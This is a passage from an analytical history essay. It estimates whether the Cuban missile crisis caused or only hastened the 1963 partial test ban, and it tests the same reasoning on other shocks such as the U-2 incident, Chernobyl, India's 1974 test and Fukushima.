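One objection to this sorting is that the quarrel with China was not independent of the crisis. Chinese leaders first praised the Soviet defence of Cuba, then attacked Khrushchev for backing down. On 26 October 1962 the CIA was already reporting complaints in Beijing that Moscow had been "weak-kneed", according to The National Interest's *The Strange Story of Russia and China's 1960s Nuclear Weapons Break-Up*. The two parties were still arguing about Cuba in July 1963, and the Soviet party's letter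 of 14 July defended Khrushchev's view that Kennedy had behaved reasonably during the crisis.

The crisis may also have given Khrushchev a new reason to want a treaty. Taubman argues that he needed to show the Chinese that concessions over Cuba could lead to agreements with Washington. Zhukov similarly told Cousins that Khrushchev had to have "some results" from his policy towards the West, or there would have to be a major change in the Soviet attitude. If Taubman is right, China mattered to Khrushchev partly because of the crisis.

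This objection means we cannot count the whole effect of the quarrel as part of the baseline. But the quarrel was already serious before the crisis. Moscow had refused to give China a sample atomic bomb in 1959, withdrawn its specialists in 1960 and broken with Albania, China's ally, in 1961. Clemens describes relations as moving "almost inexorably" towards an open break, and mentions another scholar who thought them virtually beyond repair after the summer of 1959. Attempts at mediation in 1962 failed before the crisis began.

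Without the Cuban crisis, China and the Soviet Union might have quarrelled over India instead. China and India went to war in October 1962, and Mao Zedong later suspected that Khrushchev had supported China only to secure its backing over Cuba. If Mao was right, Khrushchev would have had less reason to take China's side had there been no crisis.

So the crisis probably brought the open break with China forward, perhaps by some months or a year. There is little sign that relations would have recovered without it. If the break was the main reason Khrushchev gave up the pause, then at most the crisis hastened the treaty by hastening the break.

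### Did the crisis delay a treaty?

The crisis could also have delayed an agreement. In the weeks before it, both leaders were aiming for an agreement by 1 January 1963. Clemens points out that Soviet delegates in Geneva had moved towards a partial ban on 29 August and 3 September, although they still wanted a pause in underground tests. Clemens also notes that *Pravda* said the new position opened the way to agreement. The crisis then took up most of the leaders' attention for several weeks.

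The crisis may have caused further delay by changing what was being negotiated. Before it, Khrushchev and Kennedy were discussing a partial test ban and the length of a pause in testing. Afterwards, Khrushchev's offer of inspections revived hopes for a comprehensive ban, and the negotiators spent the winter and spring on a dispute they never resolved. Mastny's view that the crisis left Khrushchev too weak to compromise also suggests that it delayed an agreement.

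An agreement by 1 January was still unlikely, because neither leader had given way on the pause. At the central estimate of 2 percent a month, the chance of an agreement between mid-October and 1 January was about 5 percent. Even at 6 percent a month, it was about 14 percent.

The crisis delayed the treaty only if the governments would otherwise have signed before August 1963. Under the same central estimate, the chance of that is about one in six. That is too large to ignore, so the crisis may not have brought the treaty forward at all.

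If they had not signed by then, the prospects would probably have been improving. The test series were over, relations with China were getting worse, and another failure over inspections would have left a partial ban as the only realistic option. That supports a monthly rate above the central estimate from the summer of 1963. At 4 percent a month, the chance of a treaty by the end of 1964 would have been about even. If Khrushchev had kept demanding a pause and the rate had stayed at 2 percent, the chance would have been about 29 percent.

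## Asking how long the chance of a treaty would have lasted

If governments that keep negotiating have a 2 percent chance of signing a treaty each month, they will probably sign one within three years. Whether the missile crisis caused the partial test ban or only brought it forward therefore depends on whether the three governments would have had that long to negotiate without the crisis. If the chance of a treaty had ended before they signed, there would have been no agreement.

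The developments that might most obviously have ended the chance of a treaty are Kennedy's death on 22 November 1963, Khrushchev's removal on 14 October 1964, China's first nuclear test two days later, the war in Vietnam, and the dispute over a proposed NATO nuclear force. To judge whether they would have, we have to look at how the superpowers behaved later in the 1960s. This evidence is limited because the partial test ban already existed by then. The ban may have made later treaties easier to reach, and we cannot observe whether the governments would have agreed to it later if they had not already done so.

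### Johnson after Kennedy

Lyndon Johnson became president thirteen months after the crisis, and he would almost certainly have kept seeking a partial test ban if none had been signed by then. According to McDonnell (2023) in *Working with the Adversary*, a study of nuclear cooperation between rival powers, reducing the risk of nuclear war was Johnson's highest ambition in foreign policy. Johnson also felt bound to continue what Kennedy had begun. He even kept up the plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force, though Kennedy had privately wanted to drop it. He later explained, "I thought Kennedy was for it, and it was mine to carry on." Johnson was therefore very unlikely to have dropped the test ban, which Kennedy had offered publicly and pursued in private letters.

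The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's (1968) official history of its work under Johnson found no radical change of policy either. In January 1964 Johnson sent the Geneva conference a programme that included a comprehensive test ban and a freeze on strategic missiles. In April he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister announced parallel cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons. Nobody inspected these cuts, and the agency doubted that the Soviet Union made all of its share. Still, the leaders were making arrangements with each other within five months of Kennedy's assassination.

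After Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, a new president facing an election might have needed some extra months to get a treaty through the Senate, but the chance of a treaty probably would not have ended then. Without the missile crisis, the assassination might not have happened at all, since so much depended on one afternoon in Dallas.

### Khrushchev's successors

Khrushchev's removal is more likely to have ended the chance of a treaty, because the main uncertainty in the baseline was what Moscow would accept. His successors were at first more careful about offending China. After the Chinese test, Premier Zhou Enlai proposed a world summit on nuclear disarmament, and Alexei Kosygin, the new Soviet premier, was the only leader of a nuclear power to reply favourably. If Khrushchev accepted a partial ban mainly to isolate China, his successors had less reason to want one, at least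 for a while.

The Soviet position on underground tests is better evidence. By 1965 many of the non-aligned countries wanted a *threshold treaty*, which would ban only underground tests above a certain size. According to the chapter on the comprehensive ban in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history (1968), the Soviet delegate accepted an Egyptian version that added a voluntary pause in the smaller tests. The Soviet Union was still asking for this combination in 1966, but the United States refused any pause without inspections.

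The combination of a threshold treaty and a pause resembled Khrushchev's condition of September 1962, which suggests that the demand for a pause was a settled Soviet preference and might have outlasted him. Officials at the American arms control agency thought Moscow would eventually accept a threshold treaty without the pause, but they never found out because they could not persuade their own government to propose one.

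On the other hand, Andrei Gromyko stayed on as foreign minister, and the new leadership signed two nuclear treaties within four years. The change of leaders probably lowered the monthly chance of a treaty, but there is little sign that it fell to zero. If the crisis weakened Khrushchev politically, as Mastny thinks, he might also have stayed in power longer without it.

### China's bomb, Vietnam and the NATO fleet

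Kennedy's advisers had hoped that a test ban would, among other things, put pressure on Beijing to give up its weapons programme, and China's test of 16 October 1964 ended that hope. But a ban among the three powers would still have stopped the fallout from their own tests, and they had never made it depend on China. The draft of August 1962 already allowed a country to withdraw if tests by an outsider endangered its security.

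The test also made both superpowers more eager to stop other countries from following China. Johnson set up a committee on the problem in November 1964, and in December he told Gromyko he was anxious that others might copy the Chinese. Gromyko said his government felt the same. A partial ban would have helped somewhat, but not a great deal, because a country could still develop a bomb by testing underground. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the actual treaty did slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

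American and Soviet statements suggest that the Vietnam War was unlikely to end the chance of a treaty, even after the United States began its bombing campaign in March 1965. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the war had "less direct effect" on arms control talks than people might have supposed, probably because nobody was using nuclear weapons in it. The agency was describing its own work, but the Soviet side said something similar. McDonnell reports that in October 1966 Gromyko made it clear to Johnson and Rusk that Moscow would pursue a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons despite Vietnam.

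The proposed NATO fleet blocked a treaty for a time. Moscow would not sign an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons that let West Germany share in a nuclear force, and in late 1964 Gromyko warned that his government would regard the fleet as a hostile act. The negotiators resolved the dispute only after Washington had dropped the plan in the autumn of 1966. But the objection did not apply to a test ban, which does not govern who controls the weapons, and Khrushchev signed the partial ban in 1963 while the fleet was still official American policy. Had NATO built the fleet, relations might have become too bad for any agreement, but the plan was already losing support in Washington by the end of 1964.

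### The price of the Joint Chiefs' support

A less obvious threat came from the American military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep testing in every environment, and in the summer of 1963 they accepted the partial ban only on conditions, which Burr and Montford summarise as concerning nuclear testing and the expansion of the country's own means of monitoring the treaty. The government quickly showed that it meant to continue testing. According to the U.S. State Department, officials began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests in August 1963, the month the three governments signed the treaty.

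A later treaty would probably have been harder to secure, because the Chiefs became steadily more hostile to limits on testing. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency traces this change through the Chiefs' memoranda. In August 1965 they judged that the military disadvantages of a comprehensive ban outweighed its advantages. In February 1967 they wanted the government to cut back its efforts to reach any further limit. By July 1968 the military staff was worried that Washington might be "confronted by a Soviet acceptance" of its own proposal.

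These were objections to restricting underground tests, which the partial ban allowed. But one of the main reasons for the objections was the race to build missile defences. Glenn Seaborg, who still chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said that even a threshold treaty would prevent the United States from developing powerful warheads for use at high altitude. Without the partial ban, the Chiefs would have had a strong reason to test such warheads at high altitude.

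They could not dictate policy. In January 1966 they tried to have the comprehensive ban deleted from a presidential message to Geneva, but Rusk kept it in. Their testimony could still have persuaded the Senate to reject a treaty, however. February 1967 would be a better choice than November 1963 for the month after which a partial ban had become very difficult.

### How much the later treaties prove

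In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on celestial bodies. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. At least one of these treaties came after each candidate on the list. American and Soviet officials began discussing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the spring of 1962 and did not agree on its central article until November 1966, so more than four years of deadlock did not mean that agreement was impossible.

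The two later treaties are weak evidence that the partial ban could also have waited until 1968, because they required little of the superpowers. The United States had no plans to station nuclear weapons in space, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let both countries keep the weapons they had. McDonnell argues that rivals cooperate more readily on nuclear risks when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders take a long view, and when cheating is hard to hide. Cheating on a partial test ban would have been hard to hide, but the question of advantage was a problem, since the Soviet Union objected in 1962 that the United States was ahead in underground testing.

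A limit on underground tests is a closer comparison, because it too would have restricted weapons development. The superpowers did not agree on one until 1974, when the Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped tests at 150 kilotons. That delay makes the later record look less encouraging.

The comparison may be too gloomy, though. Kaysen estimated that a partial ban might have set the Soviet programme back by about a year, and that disadvantage could shrink as Soviet scientists gained experience. The partial ban also avoided the question of whether anyone could detect a small underground test, which took up much of the argument over a threshold. So the later treaties are some evidence that the chance of a treaty would have survived past 1964, but they do not show that it would have stayed as good as before.

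### The estimates for 1963

The table combines the three monthly rates from the pre-crisis record with three closing dates. Each figure is the chance that the three governments would never have signed a partial ban without the crisis, calculated as e^(−hT) in the notation used earlier. The table includes July 1968 because the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that the two superpowers could still reach an agreement by then, although no particular event ended the chance of a partial ban that month.

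| Monthly rate | Closing date November 1963 (13 months after the crisis) | Closing date October 1964 (24 months) | Closing date July 1968 (68 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88%, cause of the outcome | 79%, cause of the outcome | 51%, undecided |
| 2% | 77%, cause of the outcome | 62%, cause of the outcome | 26%, accelerant |
| 6% | 46%, undecided | 24%, accelerant | 2%, accelerant |

As a rough rule, the table labels the crisis a cause of the outcome above 60 percent and an accelerant below 30 percent. Other cut-offs would be just as defensible, and the 62 percent in the middle of the table is only just above the cut-off for a cause.

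The choice of row depends mostly on whether Khrushchev meant his demand for a pause in underground tests. The top row fits best if he did, and the bottom row if he was only bargaining and the failure of the inspection talks and the quarrel with China would soon have made him give way. The Soviet position of 1965 and 1966 is a reason to choose a slightly higher row.

Which column to choose depends on how much the treaty needed Kennedy and Khrushchev personally. Readers who believe only these two could have made the agreement will choose November 1963, despite what Johnson said about continuity. Those who think it needed Khrushchev but not Kennedy will choose October 1964. The last column is for readers who think the treaty came from interests that any leaders of the two countries would have shared.

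The two choices matter about equally. At 2 percent a month, moving from the first column to the last lowers the figure by 51 points. With the closing date in October 1964, moving from the top row to the bottom lowers it by 55. Two historians could therefore agree on every document and still disagree about whether the crisis caused the treaty, because one thinks Khrushchev's fall mattered more.

The evidence on the candidates does not fit any one column. It suggests that the chance of a treaty shrank after October 1964 but did not disappear. Suppose the chance was 2 percent a month until then and 1 percent a month until July 1968. The chance of no treaty by the end of that period is then 40 percent. If the monthly chance had risen to 4 percent between August 1963 and October 1964, as the end of the test series and the worsening quarrel with China might suggest, the chance of no treaty falls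 to about 30 percent. On these assumptions, a partial ban would more likely than not have come without the crisis.

Two adjustments to these figures work in opposite directions. First, the figures all assume that agreement was possible, and perhaps it was not. If there was a one in five chance that neither leader would ever have given way over the pause, the 40 percent becomes 52 and the 2 percent in the corner of the table becomes 21, so the 2 percent is much less secure than it looks.

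The other adjustment concerns the table's assumption that the crisis led to the signing of August 1963. If the crisis only doubled a rate of 2 percent, a treaty signed that month was equally likely to have resulted from the crisis or from the ordinary course of events. With a closing date in October 1964, the chance that the partial ban needed the crisis would be about 37 percent instead of 62, which is one half multiplied by the 74 percent chance that nothing else would have produced a treaty in the time left. Since the crisis does not explain Khrushchev's decisive concession very well, this adjustment deserves at least as much weight as the first.

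### What a delay would have cost

Even if the crisis only brought the treaty forward, the time it saved could have been valuable. Without the crisis, the governments might have signed after August 1963 but before the chance of a treaty ended. In those cases, with a 2 percent probability of signing each month, the average delay would have been about seven months if the chance ended in October 1964, and about two years if it lasted until July 1968.

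The three powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, or about 38 a year. At that pace, a seven-month delay would have meant about 22 more, and a two-year delay about 77. Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific and 23 Chinese ones after the treaty. A two-year delay could therefore have added about as many atmospheric explosions as those two countries, which stayed out of the treaty, carried out through 1980.

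Estimating illness from the number of tests is much harder. American health agencies tentatively estimate that fallout from the 1950s led to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, or roughly 1,100 for each year of the decade. At that rate, a two-year delay might have led to about 2,000 American deaths, as well as others abroad that the figure leaves out. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the harm depends on the size and location of the explosions as well as their number.

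An average rate of testing is also misleading because governments tested in bursts. The United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, some of them underground, and both had finished by the end of December 1962. A seven-month delay in the treaty might have allowed no additional atmospheric tests, but a three-year delay could have allowed another full series on each side. Kaysen expected another series from each if the two countries kept testing in response to each other.

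The United States and the Soviet Union might have held back from testing even without a treaty. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 34 American senators proposed in May 1963 that the United States stop testing in the atmosphere and under water even if Moscow refused a partial ban. Kennedy's promise of 10 June went less far, because it made American restraint depend on that of other countries. If both sides had kept to this, a delay in the treaty would have added little fallout. But the moratorium of 1958 had rested on similar promises, and it collapsed after less than three years.

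The treaty also did not end fallout from the signatories' own tests. In January 1965 a Soviet underground explosion released debris that American monitors detected outside the Soviet Union, and that April an American test vented radioactive material into the air. The treaty forbids underground explosions that spread debris beyond a country's borders, but American officials never agreed even among themselves on how much debris would count as a violation. Each side complained about the other's tests, but both stayed in the treaty. These releases were much smaller than the fallout from open-air tests, so they hardly affect the comparison.

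### Did the partial ban postpone a comprehensive one?

The main objection to treating an earlier treaty as a plain benefit is that the partial ban removed the fallout people were protesting about, and with it most of the public pressure for a ban on all tests. If so, the crisis may have helped to delay a comprehensive ban by bringing the partial one forward.

Some of what followed fits this argument. Kimball and Boese call open-air explosions the most visible and strongly opposed part of the arms race, and the treaty moved testing out of public view. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* records that underground testing increased afterwards. In 1967, while the Geneva negotiators were busy with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, neither superpower mentioned a comprehensive ban for months. The Joint Chiefs had also accepted the partial ban on terms that gave underground testing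 official approval, which would have been hard to withdraw.

In the spring of 1963, Washington was asking for seven inspections a year and Moscow was offering at most three. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, its director, William Foster, told colleagues in July 1965 that better instruments now made three inspections as good as seven had been in 1963. He had already suggested that the government consider accepting two or three if Moscow offered them again. If fallout had kept the public angry and the negotiators talking for two more years, the Soviet offer of three might have been enough.

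But Khrushchev had withdrawn that offer before the negotiators agreed on the partial ban, so the treaty's calming effect on the public cannot explain the withdrawal. In 1966 Soviet officials again ruled out any on-site inspection, and the British Foreign Office concluded late that year that Moscow wanted to keep testing. In Washington, Foster's calculation did not persuade the Chiefs, who thought that a few inspections would make little difference because a well-hidden test would give nobody a reason to ask for one.

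Pressure from abroad also continued. In December 1966 the UN General Assembly voted by 100 to 1 for a treaty against underground tests "without any further delay". A similar resolution passed by 103 to 1 the next year. Both superpowers voted for it, but neither changed its terms. American senators could ignore diplomats' votes more easily than marches by worried parents. Still, public anger about fallout had not produced a comprehensive ban even at its height, between 1958 and 1963.

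A later attempt points to the same obstacles. *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard 2012), a Columbia University thesis, describes how President Jimmy Carter reopened the question of a comprehensive ban in 1977. By the end of that year, American, Soviet and British negotiators had agreed on 90 to 95 percent of a text, with no fallout scare to push them. The Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department then objected that a permanent ban would make American weapons less reliable and that Moscow could cheat. Carter cut the proposed length to five years at most, and the treaty stalled. Governments could therefore get close to a comprehensive ban without public alarm, but a frightened public might have helped them overcome opposition from the military and the weapons agencies.

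How much was lost depends on how likely a comprehensive ban was without the partial one. We can estimate this with the same crude method that gave the monthly rates for a partial ban. By July 1963 the negotiators had gone nearly 57 months without a comprehensive treaty, which suggests a chance of about 0.9 percent a month, or 40 percent by July 1968. That is almost certainly too high, because the Soviet Union was refusing all inspections and the United States insisted on them. About 10 percent seems more reasonable, and the partial ban probably didn't eliminate that chance entirely.

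A few percentage points could still matter, because a comprehensive ban would have done much more to slow the arms race. MacDonald suggests that a total ban at that time could have prevented the hydrogen bomb and warheads small enough for several to fit on one missile. A ban in 1963 could not have prevented the hydrogen bomb, which both superpowers had tested in the 1950s, but the claim about smaller warheads is more plausible. In January 1966 the Joint Chiefs listed missiles with several independently aimed warheads among the weapons they needed to develop, and said that this work would require underground tests larger than a threshold treaty would allow.

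## Checking the method against other shocks

The estimate that a partial ban would more likely than not have come in 1963 without the missile crisis depends on guesses about a single case. We can test the same reasoning on other shocks to see whether it gives believable answers. For each one, we can ask whether a text existed before the shock, how long governments then took to agree, what would have ended the chance of an agreement, and what the shock added to the terms.

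### The U-2 and the treaty of 1960

The U-2 incident is a useful check because it worked against an agreement. It helped break up the Paris summit of 16 May 1960, where the leaders might have settled the last points of a test ban.

The terms came from an exchange of offers that spring, which *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reconstructs from the conference records. On 19 March Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, offered to ban all tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and outer space, and all underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. American officials equated that magnitude with an explosion of about 20 kilotons. He also proposed a moratorium on smaller underground tests while scientists looked for better ways to detect them. Ten days later Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, accepted the moratorium in principle, provided that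 the countries declared it separately and agreed on its length. On 3 May the Soviet delegation conditionally accepted most of the Western position. Jacobson and Stein conclude that by 12 May the two sides had "a mutually acceptable framework for a test ban treaty".

The leaders still had to settle inspections and the length of the moratorium. According to Burr and Montford, American officials decided on about 20 inspections a year at a meeting on 10 May, and Moscow had not officially named a figure. Moscow wanted the moratorium to last four or five years, while the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion* from 28 March records that Eisenhower would not go beyond two. The governments also disagreed about what would happen when it ended. Moscow did not want the parties to be released automatically if the research had failed, and the Western governments wanted to be free to test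 again.

The gap over inspections was larger than it looked. In July 1960 Moscow finally proposed a figure of three inspections. Bad feeling after the U-2 incident probably doesn't explain such a low offer, since Senator Clinton Anderson had already said in March that Soviet delegates were privately mentioning two or three. Khrushchev would probably have arrived in Paris with roughly the same number.

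More monitoring posts might have narrowed the gap. In April, Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, told Congress that 16 inspections a year would cover 30 percent of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union. If Moscow accepted 25 monitoring posts instead of 21, six inspections would cover the same share. But six was still twice what Moscow eventually offered, and it later proposed only 15 posts for the first phase.

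The scientists' talks were in trouble too. They met in Geneva from 11 May to plan the research on detection, and at first they got on well, although Khrushchev had announced the capture of the U-2's pilot four days earlier. But on 14 May, two days before the summit collapsed, the Soviet scientists ruled out any experiments in their country on *decoupling*, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The Americans thought these experiments essential.

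The larger change came afterwards. On 27 May Tsarapkin announced that the Soviet Union would do no research on its own territory. The conference adopted only one more piece of treaty language that year, an annex on privileges and immunities. The historian George Herring, quoted by Dickinson College (2020), writes that the affair "ended any chance of substantive negotiations before the November elections". Jacobson and Stein, however, leave open whether Khrushchev broke up the summit because of the flights, rivals at home, or tension with China. If the reason was his rivals or China, he might have found another occasion.

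The natural closing date was the end of Eisenhower's term in January 1961, eight months after the summit, though it was not a firm one because the main candidates to succeed him had promised to honour a moratorium. Without the U-2 incident, the chance of a treaty by then was about 15 percent at a monthly rate of 2 percent, 33 percent at 5 percent, and 55 percent at 10 percent. The framework and the attention of both leaders justify a higher rate than the average for 1958 to 1962, but the gap over inspections makes 10 percent a month hard to defend, so a chance of about one in three by January seems reasonable.

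The U-2 incident therefore probably removed a one-in-three chance of a different treaty rather than delaying the treaty of 1963. The 1960 text included monitoring posts, inspections and a limit on underground tests, none of which are in the 1963 treaty. Either treaty would have stopped open-air tests, so for fallout the loss was a possible delay of three years, which included the heavy test series of 1961 and 1962. Underground tests had no such limit until the threshold treaty of 1974, which set one more than seven times as high as the 1960 one.

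### The hotline

The hotline agreement of 20 June 1963 came eight months after the missile crisis. Diplomats had discussed faster communication between Washington and Moscow before the crisis, but as a small part of disarmament plans that were making no progress. During the crisis, Kennedy's and Khrushchev's messages took hours to arrive, which gave both governments a reason to pursue the idea separately.

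It is hard to think of anything that would soon have ended the chance of a hotline. The link cost little, required neither country to give up weapons, and would stay useful for as long as both had missiles. Without the crisis, they would probably still have set one up within several years, perhaps after a smaller scare. The crisis therefore only brought the hotline forward, though it is almost certainly why the link came in 1963.

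### Chernobyl and the two conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One obliges governments to give early warning of an accident that could affect other countries, and the other sets out how they can ask for and provide help.

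Much of this had already been written down. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces it to an assistance agreement among the Nordic countries in 1963 and to model agreements that the IAEA circulated in 1967. Non-binding guidelines on assistance followed in January 1984. Experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then helped to prepare the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). These guidelines advised neighbouring countries to report any release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The convention on early warning uses almost the same words.

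On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's board asked for two agreements that took the guidelines into account (IAEA, 1986). Experts from 62 countries had finished both texts by mid-August. Because so much had been prepared in advance, Chernobyl seems at first to have only brought the agreements forward.

The best evidence against that is *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), which the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, published seven months before the Chernobyl accident. GAO found that countries had good reason to want an agreement. In a 1982 survey, 44 of 56 countries said they might need outside help after a major radiation accident, and American officials wanted to settle legal liability and expenses in advance. But most countries were content with guidelines and unwilling to commit themselves even to developing a binding agreement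 on assistance.

After Chernobyl, GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* reported that most members now thought it necessary to make the guidelines binding on those who signed. It attributed part of this change to the Soviet failure to give prompt warning. This is unusually good evidence of a shock's effect, because GAO described governments' attitudes both before and after it. The evidence is weaker for the convention on early warning, since the refusals GAO recorded in 1985 were about assistance.

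The record before the accident supports the same conclusion. Nearly 19 years, or about 226 months, passed between the model agreements and Chernobyl without a worldwide convention. Adding one event to this count of zero, as with the test ban talks, gives a rate of about 0.4 percent a month. At that rate, the chance of a convention was about 2 percent within five months and about 41 percent within ten years. The upper bound from the rule of three is 1.3 percent a month, which gives an 80 percent chance within ten years. The higher rate may be more accurate for early warning, where work had been speeding up since 1982.

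Conventions on nuclear accidents are useful for as long as reactors are running, so there was no obvious date by which they had to be agreed. If an agreement at any time in the following thirty years would have counted as the same outcome, Chernobyl probably only brought the conventions forward, especially since another accident might have had the same effect. But it probably helped cause the outcome if we count a delay of more than ten years as a failure. The second reading seems more useful, because a warning system needs to be in place before the next accident.

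Chernobyl turned advice into an obligation and extended it from neighbouring countries to every country that joined. But the experts disagreed about which accidents the early-warning convention should cover, and the IAEA record of their meeting includes rival proposals in an annex. GAO also notes that neither convention deals with preventing accidents or running reactors safely.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, seems to overstate the Cold War's role when it writes that Cold War tensions had previously blocked these conventions. Soviet experts had worked on the guidelines two years before the accident, and GAO describes mainly legal and financial obstacles to an assistance agreement. The Cold War did hinder a related project, the IAEA's system for reporting reactor incidents, which American officials hesitated to join because they doubted that the Soviet bloc would share its information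 fully.

### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and described the test as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The test led to two sets of export rules, and the method gives a different result for each.

The first was a list of nuclear goods that exporters would sell only under international safeguards, meaning checks that the buyer was not using the goods for weapons. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting countries, had been working on the list since 1971 and published it in September 1974. Its members had largely agreed on the list before India's test, so the test can hardly have brought publication forward by more than a few months.

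The second set came from a new body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven exporting countries began meeting in London in 1975, agreed on guidelines in 1977 and published them in early 1978. The guidelines are not a treaty, but they went further than the list. They called for restraint in selling the technology for enriching uranium and for extracting plutonium from used fuel, both of which can produce material for bombs. The group also included France, which was outside both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Zangger Committee.

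No draft of the group's stricter guidelines seems to have existed before India's test, which is a reason to call the test a cause. But French companies were planning to sell plutonium extraction plants to Pakistan and South Korea, and West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil both enrichment and plutonium extraction technology. Those sales would have alarmed Washington even without the test. They also set a series of deadlines, because restraint would come too late for any country that had already received its plant. India's test was probably a cause of the guidelines, but these other pressures make it impossible to be confident.

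### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, in part at a site the IAEA already visited regularly. The agency had mostly been checking the material Iraq declared. Its agreements, based on a model from the early 1970s, allowed it to ask for special inspections elsewhere, but it had never used that power to look for a hidden programme.

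In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must report much more about its nuclear activities, give inspectors wider access and let them take environmental samples. Agreement took about six years, compared with five months after Chernobyl. One likely reason is that there was no draft to start from. Another is that governments had to open more of their own industry to inspection, which is a larger concession than promising to notify other countries of a nuclear accident.

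Events outside Iraq also had an influence in those six years. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection, and South Africa revealed that it had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Either might have led to stricter rules without the discoveries in Iraq. But inspectors were suspicious of North Korea partly because of what they had learned in Iraq, so that case was not an entirely separate route to the protocol. The previous rules had lasted almost twenty years with little sign of revision, so Iraq was probably a cause of the outcome over the following decade, though later discoveries could have produced something similar eventually.

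### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules, and the European Commission appointed a group of experts, but no treaty followed. The Option Space, an online newsletter, argues that none did because the accident caused no harm across a border and exposed failures the United States could fix by itself.

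Three Mile Island contributed to later agreements. According to *The IAEA Emergency Response System*, the accident prompted the agency to review its arrangements and issue guidelines on cooperation between countries. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) date the start of that work to a board resolution of February 1982. Collins and Emmerson, in *The Agency's role in emergency planning and preparedness for nuclear accidents*, report that an expert group recognised the need for outside help that July. The drafters of the 1986 agreements started from these guidelines. Counting only treaties would miss Three Mile Island's effect and attribute it to Chernobyl.

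The Fukushima accident of March 2011, which followed an earthquake and tsunami in Japan, is harder to explain. The Option Space notes that the accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The IAEA was better placed to draft a treaty than it had been in 1986, and governments could have strengthened an existing convention on reactor safety. Switzerland proposed a binding amendment, but in February 2015 governments adopted a declaration instead.

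One reason Fukushima did not lead to a new binding agreement may be that Chernobyl had already produced the easier ones. In 1986 governments had no general duty to warn each other of an accident, but by 2011 they did. The next step was to commit to improving their own reactors, which could be expensive. Fukushima also did far less radiological harm outside Japan than Chernobyl did outside the Soviet Union. Whatever the reason, a severe accident, an experienced agency and a proposed text were not enough to produce a binding agreement.

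### Why the failures have to be counted

Some draft text already existed before most of the shocks that led to agreements, but looking only at those shocks cannot show that a draft turns a shock into an agreement. Suppose there have been 40 shocks, agreements followed eight of them, and all eight had a draft ready. If the other 32 also had drafts ready, the drafts would not explain why only eight led to agreements.

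| | If 10 of the 40 shocks had a draft | If 36 of the 40 shocks had a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements after shocks with a draft | 8 of 10 | 8 of 36 |
| Agreements after shocks without a draft | 0 of 30 | 0 of 4 |

In the first column, a draft looks very important. In the second, most shocks with a draft led to no agreement, and there are too few shocks without one to make a comparison. Someone who studied only the eight successes would see the same evidence in both columns, which is why choosing cases by their outcome is a *selection error*.

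The same error makes shocks look more effective than they are. If serious scares happen at random, once every two years on average, then 31 percent of treaties will follow one within nine months by chance alone. Governments can also reach agreements without a disaster. The Option Space mentions the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which were negotiated before anything had gone badly wrong.

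Several studies have tried to avoid this error. McDonnell studies failures alongside successes, including Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of July 1955 for the United States and the Soviet Union to allow flights over each other's territory, which Moscow rejected within two weeks. However, the study starts from attempts at cooperation, so it would miss a shock after which nobody proposed anything. Chatham House includes the WannaCry attack of 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and produced very little international governance. The Option Space selects cases with different results, but it also selects ones that people often discuss, and shocks that changed nothing are less likely to be famous.

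Adding Three Mile Island and Fukushima helps, but it does not produce a fair sample. We can use these cases to see how shocks work and to reject the idea that a draft is always enough, but not to estimate how often a shock leads to an agreement.

### The verdicts

| Shock | Agreement | Text before the shock? | Time to agreement | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 incident, 1960 | Test ban with a limit on underground tests | Yes, unfinished | Never signed | Removed about a one-in-three chance of a treaty | Fairly high that it did harm, low on how much |
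| Missile crisis, 1962 | Partial test ban | Yes | 9 months | More likely an accelerant | Low |
| Missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline | Only within larger plans | 8 months | Accelerant | Fairly high |
| India's test, 1974 | Suppliers' guidelines | Only for a simpler list | Over 3 years | Probably a cause | Low |
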